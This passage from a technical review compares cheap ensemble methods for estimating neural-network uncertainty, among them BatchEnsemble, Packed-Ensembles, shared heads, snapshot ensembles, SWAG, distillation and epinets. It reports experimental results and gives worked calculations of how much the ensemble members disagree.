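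| Monte Carlo dropout | all weights | which units are off | 262,144 | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble | the weight matrix | 1,024 scaling factors each | 266,240 | 4 |
| MIMO | all hidden layers | input and output layers | 262,144 | about 1 |
| Packed-Ensembles (α = 2, γ = 1) | nothing | all weights, at half the width | 262,144 | about 1 |
| Heads on one trunk | the trunk | the heads | 262,144 | about 1 |

### Is BatchEnsemble an ensemble?

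Zamyatin and colleagues compared BatchEnsemble, dropout and a deep ensemble, using four members for each. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 75 epochs (passes through the data) and averaged the results over five seeds. They used the house numbers in SVHN as the unfamiliar images.

| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Log loss, CIFAR-10 | Mutual information, CIFAR-10 | Mutual information, SVHN | FPR95, SVHN |
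|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.941 | 0.237 | – | – | 0.318 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.936 | 0.210 | 0.022 | 0.122 | 0.324 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.938 | 0.230 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.297 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 0.152 | 0.037 | 0.277 | 0.199 |

BatchEnsemble's spread was about a twentieth of the deep ensemble's on familiar images and an even smaller fraction on unfamiliar ones. Its accuracy, log loss and FPR95 were close to those of one network. The summed variance of the class probabilities never exceeds the mutual information in nats, so with a spread this small, averaging the members improved the Brier score by no more than about 0.002.

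Dropout's spread on CIFAR-10 was more than half the deep ensemble's, but its accuracy was slightly lower than a single network's and its FPR95 was no better. On the most strongly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout's accuracy was 57.8% and the deep ensemble's was 57.5%, although dropout's mutual information was only half as large (0.088 against 0.176). The dropout result needs some care because Zamyatin and colleagues describe training this network without dropout and switching it on only at test time, while Gal and Ghahramani's Bayesian interpretation assumes dropout during training.

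The detector behind the FPR95 figures used the top-class confidence of the averaged prediction, so those figures do not measure the spread directly. BatchEnsemble's mutual information was about five times as high on house numbers as on CIFAR-10, compared with 7.5 times for the deep ensemble, so its spread did respond to unfamiliar images. Even a spread this small could rank images well. But someone who read the 0.010 as an amount of epistemic uncertainty would conclude that the network had almost nothing to learn about house numbers.

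To test whether the members differed, Zamyatin and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on MNIST digits. BatchEnsemble's members almost always chose the same class, whether the images showed clean digits, corrupted digits or clothing. Their weights pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of nearly 1. Separately trained networks often disagreed and had dissimilar weights.

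Training seems to have made the members more similar. The scaling factors in these experiments started as random numbers with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which gives two members' weights an expected similarity of 1/1.25² = 0.64 before training. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the change to the gradient common to all members overwhelming the small individual factors.

A more flexible version, which scales the entries of each 3 × 3 filter separately instead of whole channels, gave a larger spread. Mutual information rose to 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and 0.043 on house numbers, and the FPR95 fell to 0.231, but accuracy fell to 0.931. This version also loses most of the saving in weights. Each filter has 9 shared weights and 6 more per member, so four members need 33 weights, compared with 36 for four separate filters.

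### Results in favour of BatchEnsemble

Wen and co-authors reported stronger results, and Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to scale. The original experiments used wider and deeper networks, such as a ResNet-32 with four times the usual width, and trained them for 250 to 375 epochs. The single networks in those experiments were also better than usual, so Zamyatin and colleagues suspect that much of the reported gain came from the extra capacity. They add that the original benchmark does not include entropy or mutual information, so it cannot show whether the members disagreed. They propose repeating their measurements in the original settings.

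The comparisons by Laurent and colleagues partly support the idea that scale matters for accuracy. On CIFAR-100, BatchEnsemble with a large WideResNet reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for one network and 82.5% for a deep ensemble of four. With a ResNet-50, it reached only 66.6%, almost 12 points below one network. On CIFAR-10, the WideResNet version nearly matched the deep ensemble's accuracy (95.6% against 95.8%) but accepted 22.1% of the house numbers at the FPR95 threshold, compared with 12.5% for the deep ensemble and 20.4% for one network.

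Thuy and Benoit found that BatchEnsemble's spread also matched that of a deep ensemble. They trained a small convolutional network, LeNet-5, to recognise five industrial parts in 5,100 computer-generated images, then tested it on ten parts absent from its training data. BatchEnsemble and the deep ensemble had eight members each, and MIMO had three.

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Training time | Evaluation time | Stored weights |
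|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 97.72% | 0.105 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 98.53% | 0.044 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| BatchEnsemble | 98.65% | 0.050 | 1.85 | about 1.5 | about 1.1 |
| MIMO | 96.63% | 0.106 | 1.50 | about 1.15 | about 1 |

Times and weights are given as multiples of the single network's. BatchEnsemble's epistemic estimate was low on the known parts and rose on the new ones, much as the deep ensemble's did, and its members chose different classes about as often as the deep ensemble's members. When Thuy and Benoit rejected the inputs with the highest total uncertainty, BatchEnsemble was more accurate than the deep ensemble on the remaining inputs at every threshold. MIMO did about as well as the deep ensemble, even though its epistemic estimate hardly rose on the new parts. Most of its extra uncertainty there was aleatoric, so this test does not measure the quality of the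 spread.

Network size does not explain why the two studies disagree about the spread. LeNet-5 had 80,865 parameters, and the MNIST networks in which BatchEnsemble's members were nearly identical had only about 53,000 weights. How the scaling factors were initialized may matter more. Thuy and Benoit note that, in the original experiments, random signs (1 or −1) often produced more diverse members than Gaussian factors. Random signs make the members' weights uncorrelated at the start, while the Gaussian factors give them a similarity of 0.64. The studies also differ in data, architecture and number of members, so I would not treat either result as typical of BatchEnsemble without measuring how much the members disagree in the network being used.

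The savings in training time also differ. Thuy and Benoit's BatchEnsemble trained in less than a quarter of the deep ensemble's time. Zamyatin and colleagues repeated every training image once per member, so that each member saw all the data in each epoch, and their BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes to train, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble. Splitting each batch among the members takes less computation, but each member then sees only a quarter of the images in each epoch.

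### Narrow separate networks

Packed-Ensembles avoids the problem of shared weights by making each member smaller. Laurent and colleagues compared it with other methods using ResNet-50 networks and four members. With α = 2 and γ = 2, the packed version had fewer weights than one ordinary network.

| Method | Weights (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, house numbers | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
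|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 23.5 | 1.30 | 95.1% | 23.6% | 78.3% |
| BatchEnsemble | 23.6 | 5.19 | 93.9% | 20.1% | 66.6% |
| MIMO | 23.6 | 1.30 | 95.4% | 26.0% | 79.0% |
| Packed-Ensembles | 14.6 | 1.00 | 95.9% | 14.4% | 81.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 94.1 | 5.19 | 96.0% | 15.5% | 80.9% |

Packed-Ensembles did as well as the deep ensemble on every measure here, with about 16% of the weights. The method needs a network large enough to divide. With the smaller ResNet-18, it was 0.8 points less accurate than the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 points less accurate on CIFAR-100.

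The FPR95 column again uses the top-class confidence. For ImageNet, Laurent and colleagues used mutual information as the detection score for the ensembles, which tests the spread itself. Packed-Ensembles had a more useful spread than the deep ensemble on the two image sets below, although it classified fewer ImageNet photographs correctly (77.9%, compared with 79.2% for the deep ensemble and 77.8% for one network). On photographs of textures, its FPR95 was 44%, compared with 62% for the deep ensemble and 67% for BatchEnsemble. On ImageNet-O, its AUROC was 0.684, while the deep ensemble's was 0.525, close to chance.

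These packed networks had α = 3, which means 2.25 times the weights of one network and members three quarters of the usual width. The narrower members may explain the better detection, since spread tends to grow as networks get narrower. If so, the spread of a packed ensemble measures the seed variance of its narrow members and would overstate the seed variance of a full-width network.

MIMO's subnetworks also seem to differ from one another in some settings. *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction* reports that three subnetworks reached three separate regions of low loss and often disagreed in their predictions. Heads that shared one input all reached the same solution and were practically equivalent.

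### Heads that converge on one answer

To see why separate heads tend to agree, suppose the trunk stays fixed and each head is a single linear layer trained with cross-entropy and some weight decay. The loss then has a single minimum, and training moves every head towards it, whatever its random start. Heads that reach it give the same prediction for every input, even one unlike anything in the training data.

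Before that point, the spread depends on how long the heads have trained. With squared error, each step of gradient descent shrinks the difference between two heads by a fixed fraction along each direction in feature space. If the fraction is 1%, the difference falls to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps and to 0.004% after 1,000. The difference shrinks more slowly along directions that are rare in the training data. Heads that stop early may therefore disagree more on inputs unlike the training data, but the size of their disagreement depends on the training schedule.

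Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation using Variance-Gated Distributions*, observed this kind of collapse with 100 heads on one trunk. On CIFAR-10, the variance among the heads was high early in training and later fell almost to zero. This did not happen in every experiment, but where it does happen, adding more heads would not help.

Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, tried to prevent the collapse in classifiers of satellite images. They used spiking networks, which can run on low-power hardware and whose units communicate in brief pulses. The frozen trunk has about 12.5 million parameters and each head has about 0.1 million, so five heads add only 4% more parameters. The heads learn the correct labels on clean images, while a second loss term rewards them for disagreeing on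 blurred copies. The researchers chose blur because it had made five separately trained networks disagree strongly, raising their mutual information from 0.023 on clean images to as much as 0.288.

They combined three trunks with five heads each and used mutual information to detect aerial photographs from another collection, UCM. With Spikformer, one of the two architectures, the AUROC was 0.933 for heads trained in the ordinary way and 0.960 for heads trained to disagree. A deep ensemble of five complete networks, with 60% more parameters, reached 0.952. Accuracy on the familiar images was almost the same for all three. The three trunks were trained separately, so part of the ordinary heads' spread came from differences between trunks, and these figures probably understate the collapse within each trunk.

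The advantage over the deep ensemble was less clear at a fixed threshold: in the same comparison, the FPR95 was 25.8% for the heads trained to disagree and 22.4% for the deep ensemble. The deep ensemble was not trained on blurred images, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of sharing weights from that of the extra loss term. Blur is also only one way new images can differ from the training images.

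### Offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try out actions itself. Critics, the networks that predict future reward, may overrate actions missing from the recordings, and training then steers the program towards those actions. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, trained an ensemble of critics and had the program choose actions by the critics' average prediction minus several times their standard deviation. This works only if the spread is large where the critics are wrong.

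On simple walking and running tasks, BatchEnsemble, MIMO and multi-head critics were competitive with established methods, and BatchEnsemble did best of the three. Good results on these tasks are weak evidence that a method's spread is useful, because the recorded data resemble demonstrations of the desired behaviour and increasing a full ensemble from 4 critics to 64 made no noticeable difference.

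The harder tasks put a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The recordings show it running along arbitrary paths, and it gets a reward only near the goal. In one task in the largest maze, 64 separate critics scored 72.6, four scored 46.8 and the best earlier method scored 39.6. The ensembles that share weights were very unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings, whether they had 4 members or 64. They did train faster. With 64 members, separate networks trained at 11% of the speed of one critic, BatchEnsemble at 29%, MIMO at 61% and separate heads at 88%.

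Even critics with separate weights can lose their independence if they share training targets. A critic can learn to match the immediate reward plus its own estimate of future rewards, but many earlier methods gave every critic the same cautious target, computed from the whole ensemble. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that shared targets can turn the penalty for disagreement into a bonus, which happened for at least one action in 221 of 1,000 simulated datasets. In the mazes, ensembles with shared targets failed completely at both sizes, while the same networks with separate targets beat the best earlier results.

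## Cheaper ensembles from one training run, and distillation

Weight-sharing methods fit several ensemble members into one network. Another way to save computation is to train one network and keep several complete sets of its weights from different points in the run. This reduces training computation, but every prediction still needs one pass per set. In distillation, the user trains a full ensemble and then a single network to imitate it, which saves computation only at prediction time.

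### Members from one training path

Training moves a network's weights in steps, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Most schedules start with a high rate and lower it, and the weights then settle near a solution with low loss. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, repeated this several times in one run. If a cycle has C steps, the learning rate after t of them is

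α(t) = (α₀/2)(1 + cos(πt/C))

With a starting learning rate α₀ of 0.2 and a cycle of 50 epochs, the rate falls to 0.1 after 25 epochs and 0.005 after 45. At the end of the cycle, the program saves the weights as one ensemble member and raises the rate back to 0.2, which pushes the network away from the solution it had found.

On CIFAR-100, a 100-layer image classifier trained normally for 300 epochs had 19.25% error. An ensemble of six snapshots from a run of the same length had 17.41%. Saving six sets of weights from an ordinary schedule did not help (19.30%), so the learning-rate cycles matter. Starting each cycle from fresh random weights gave 18.38%, probably because 50 epochs are too few to train such a large network from scratch. In a test with a smaller network, Huang and colleagues found that the snapshots did about as well as two independently trained networks, with the training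 compute of one.

Fast geometric ensembling, which Timur Garipov and co-authors introduced in 2018, uses much shorter learning-rate cycles. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020), Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues trained most of their networks normally for 160 epochs, then saved an ensemble member every four epochs while the learning rate cycled between 0.05 and 0.0005.

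SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), by Wesley Maddox and co-authors, keeps the learning rate constant late in training and fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights the network passes through. The user can then draw any number of ensemble members from it. Storing every covariance between millions of weights is impractical, so SWAG keeps only a few directions of joint variation, 20 in the experiments of Ashukha and colleagues.

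The width of this Gaussian depends on the learning rate. Suppose the loss near a solution is ½(θ − θ*)², and each step uses a small-batch gradient with noise variance s². With a constant learning rate η, the weight θ fluctuates around θ* with variance ηs²/(2 − η). Raising the rate from 0.01 to 0.05 therefore increases the variance about fivefold, from 0.005s² to 0.026s². Doubling the training set doesn't change this variance if the batch size stays the same, whereas the variance of a Bayesian posterior would halve. The spread of SWAG members therefore measures epistemic uncertainty only if the user has matched the learning rate to the amount of data.

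### Why one path stays near one solution

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared the functions that networks compute at different points of one training run with those from separate runs. On CIFAR-10, weights from the same run gave similar predictions. So did weights sampled around the end of a run, even when those weights were far apart. Runs with different seeds produced nearly orthogonal weights and clearly different predictions. The table shows how much five members disagreed on the unfamiliar house numbers.

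| How the five members arose | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Separate seeds | 0.384 |
| Points along one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with five directions of joint variation | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights, similar to a simple form of SWAG | 0.034 |

The paper's formula sums the members' divergences without dividing by five, so these figures may be five times the mutual information, but the ratios are unaffected. Replacing separate seeds with the last method would give less than a tenth of the spread on the same images. The network in this test was small and only 71% accurate, but on harder datasets and with stronger networks, Fort and colleagues found an even wider gap between separate seeds and samples from one run.

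One explanation relies on basins, which are regions of weights with low loss. Researchers test whether two networks lie in the same basin by averaging their weights and checking whether the resulting network still works. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, applied this test to groups of five networks. Averaging the weights of separately trained CIFAR-10 networks lowered accuracy by about 72 percentage points, to about 21%. When the five networks shared the early part of their training and then continued with different data orders, averaging lowered accuracy by only 0.14 points. Jonathan Frankle and co-authors found in 2020 that runs branching from a shared starting point end in the same basin if that point is late enough in training, sometimes after only a few epochs.

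Researchers disagree about whether the members of a snapshot ensemble reach different minima. Each training cycle starts with a high learning rate, which is meant to push the network out of its basin. Huang and colleagues mixed the weights of each snapshot with those of the last one and concluded that most lay in different minima. Lion and colleagues read the same results as showing that the later snapshots share a basin, and Gillis and Trappenberg also think that snapshots usually stay in one. An experiment by Fort and colleagues supports a middle position. They tested a sampling method with a similar cyclic schedule, using three cycles of 50 epochs, and found that its members differed, but significantly less than networks trained from separate seeds.

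Leaving the basin may not be strictly necessary. Lion and colleagues started networks from one shared point and trained each to imitate a different member of an ordinary deep ensemble. The new networks stayed in one basin, yet averaging their predictions gave 77.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.9% for networks trained from the same point without imitation and 78.2% for the deep ensemble. A single basin can therefore contain quite varied functions. But ordinary training from the shared point did not find those functions, and the imitation procedure saves no training because it needs the deep ensemble first.

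Thuy and Benoit included eight snapshots in their test on industrial parts. The snapshots were 97.2% accurate, slightly worse than one ordinary network. On the ten unfamiliar parts the total uncertainty rose, but most of the increase was in the aleatoric estimate. A few early snapshots disagreed strongly with the average, while the later ones hardly differed from it, so the spread came partly from members that had not finished training. On familiar parts, where the spread should be small, it was larger than the deep ensemble's.

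### How many independent networks a cheap method is worth

Scores such as log loss are hard to compare across datasets, so Ashukha and colleagues expressed each method's result as a number of networks. They first rescaled every method's logits with the best temperature, since poor calibration is easy to fix. A method's deep-ensemble equivalent is the size of the smallest deep ensemble that matches its log loss on familiar test images, interpolated between whole numbers.

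For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, 100 members from fast geometric ensembling were equivalent to a deep ensemble of 4.7 networks. Training them took 160 + 100 × 4 = 560 epochs, less than half the roughly 1,400 needed to train 4.7 networks for 300 epochs each. But each prediction needed 100 passes instead of about five. Across the CIFAR experiments, methods that save weights along a path typically needed half to a fifth as many epochs as a deep ensemble of the same quality, but up to 25 times as much computation per prediction.

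One hundred snapshots were equivalent to 6.2 separately trained networks on CIFAR-100 and 32.6 on CIFAR-10. At 40 epochs per cycle, the snapshots took 4,000 epochs, enough to train 13 separate networks, so they used training time better than a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 and worse on CIFAR-100. The equivalent number also depends on how well the separate networks were trained. On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet, about 70 snapshots matched 100 separate networks, which made Ashukha and colleagues suspect that their separate networks had not trained long enough.

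These 2020 results are on small images and concern the averaged prediction, so they do not show that a method with an equivalent of 4.7 has a useful spread. With the M − 1 correction, deep ensembles of five and fifty members estimate the same seed variance, so ensemble size cannot serve as a scale for the spread.

### Distilling the average

Ordinary distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's averaged prediction. *Uncertainty-Aware Retinal Vessel Segmentation via Ensemble Distillation* (2025) uses a version of it to find blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The student needs one pass per image instead of one per ensemble member. The entropy of its prediction still measures total uncertainty, but doesn't separate the epistemic part from the aleatoric part.

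Consider two ensembles of two members, each giving a probability that a scan shows disease.

| | First member | Second member | Average | Average member entropy (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Ensemble B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Both students learn to predict 0.70. The mutual information is 0 in one case and 0.17 in the other, so no calculation on the student's output can recover the split.

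Showing the student each member's prediction separately does not help either. If q is the student's prediction, the average loss over the members is

(1/M) Σ D(pₘ‖q) = mutual information + D(p̄‖q)

The mutual information doesn't depend on q, so the best student still predicts the ensemble's average. To keep the spread, the student needs a different kind of output.

### Distilling the spread

Andrey Malinin and co-authors proposed distribution distillation, in which the student predicts a distribution over the members' predictions. They used a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every list of class probabilities. The student outputs one positive number αₖ per class. If α₀ is their sum, the average probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, and a larger α₀ means the members' predictions are closer together. Training treats the members' predictions at each input as independent draws from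 the student's Dirichlet and maximises their likelihood, as described in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025).

The user can then compute the two uncertainty estimates in one pass. The aleatoric part is

−Σ (αₖ/α₀) [ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. Subtracting this from the entropy of the average probabilities leaves the mutual information. For ensemble B, the best-fitting Dirichlet has parameters of about 1.96 and 0.80. Its average is 0.71 and its mutual information is 0.14 nats, reasonably close to the members' 0.70 and 0.17.

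For ensemble A, the likelihood has no maximum because the members agree exactly. The density at their common prediction keeps growing as α₀ increases, so training pushes α₀ towards infinity. Malinin's group also found that training converges poorly when there are many classes. To address this, they first fit a Dirichlet to the members and then trained the student to match it.

A Dirichlet has only one number, α₀, for the amount of disagreement. The variance it assigns to class k is p̄ₖ(1 − p̄ₖ)/(α₀ + 1), where p̄ₖ is the mean probability of that class. Suppose one ensemble member gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.2 for fox, and another gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. They agree about the fox, but a Dirichlet with the same mean must give the fox two thirds as much variance as the cat. The total spread may be about right, but its division among the classes is wrong.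 One alternative is a student with a separate output head for each member. Heads trained on the same labels tend to make similar predictions, but here each head learns to match a different member.

The student's uncertainty also depends on what produced the spread in the teacher's predictions. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trains a Dirichlet student for language models on the teacher's predictions under different prompts. The student's spread therefore reflects sensitivity to prompt wording rather than the variance across random seeds in a deep ensemble.

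### Distilled spread on unfamiliar inputs

A student is trained to match the members only at the inputs used for distillation. If these are the training images, the members mostly agree on them, so the student mainly learns to predict a large α₀. At other inputs it extrapolates, and its output does not depend on what the members predict there. If the student is a ReLU network that outputs the logarithm of each αₖ, those logarithms eventually become linear along any straight path away from the data. If any of them rises along the path, α₀ grows exponentially with distance and the mutual information falls to zero. If all of them fall, α₀ shrinks towards zero and nearly all of the student's uncertainty is counted as epistemic.

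In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg report that networks with Dirichlet outputs tend to be overconfident far from the training data. They attribute this to the Dirichlet model itself, which has no mechanism for recognising distant inputs, so a distilled student should share the problem. They describe two remedies. Prior networks also train on examples of unfamiliar data, which works only if those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the network later receives. Posterior networks instead estimate how densely the training data cover each region of the network's feature space.

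Distillation can use extra unlabelled inputs, because the ensemble members supply the targets. A user could distil on blurred photographs or photographs of other objects, and the student would learn whatever disagreement the members show there. But on inputs where all the members make the same confident mistake, a student that matched them perfectly would make it too.

### Epinets

Ian Osband and co-authors introduced the epinet, a small network attached to a large one, which produces many ensemble members without training many networks. The epinet takes the large network's features and a random list of numbers z as inputs, and its output is added to the large network's prediction. Each draw of z gives one member. A hundred members require a hundred passes through the epinet but only one through the large network, whose weights can stay fixed.

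All members train on the same labels, so the epinet could fit them with an output that doesn't depend on z, and the spread would vanish. To prevent this, part of the epinet keeps its random starting weights, as in the randomized priors described earlier. Suppose the large network has two features, φ₁ and φ₂, and φ₂ is zero for every training input. Let z be a Gaussian scalar with variance 1, and let the fixed part output z(0.5φ₁ + 0.4φ₂). The trainable part starts at zero and learns −0.5zφ₁, which removes the disagreement on the training data. At a new input with φ₂ = 2, the epinet still outputs 0.8z, so the members' predictions have a variance of 0.64.

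If φ₂ is also zero at an unfamiliar input, the variance there is zero, however different the input looks to a person. An epinet can respond only to differences that the large network's features preserve, so it would probably miss the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment whose features overlapped with those of cats. A deep ensemble is partly protected against this because each member learns its own features. As with other randomized priors, the user has to choose the scale of the spread.
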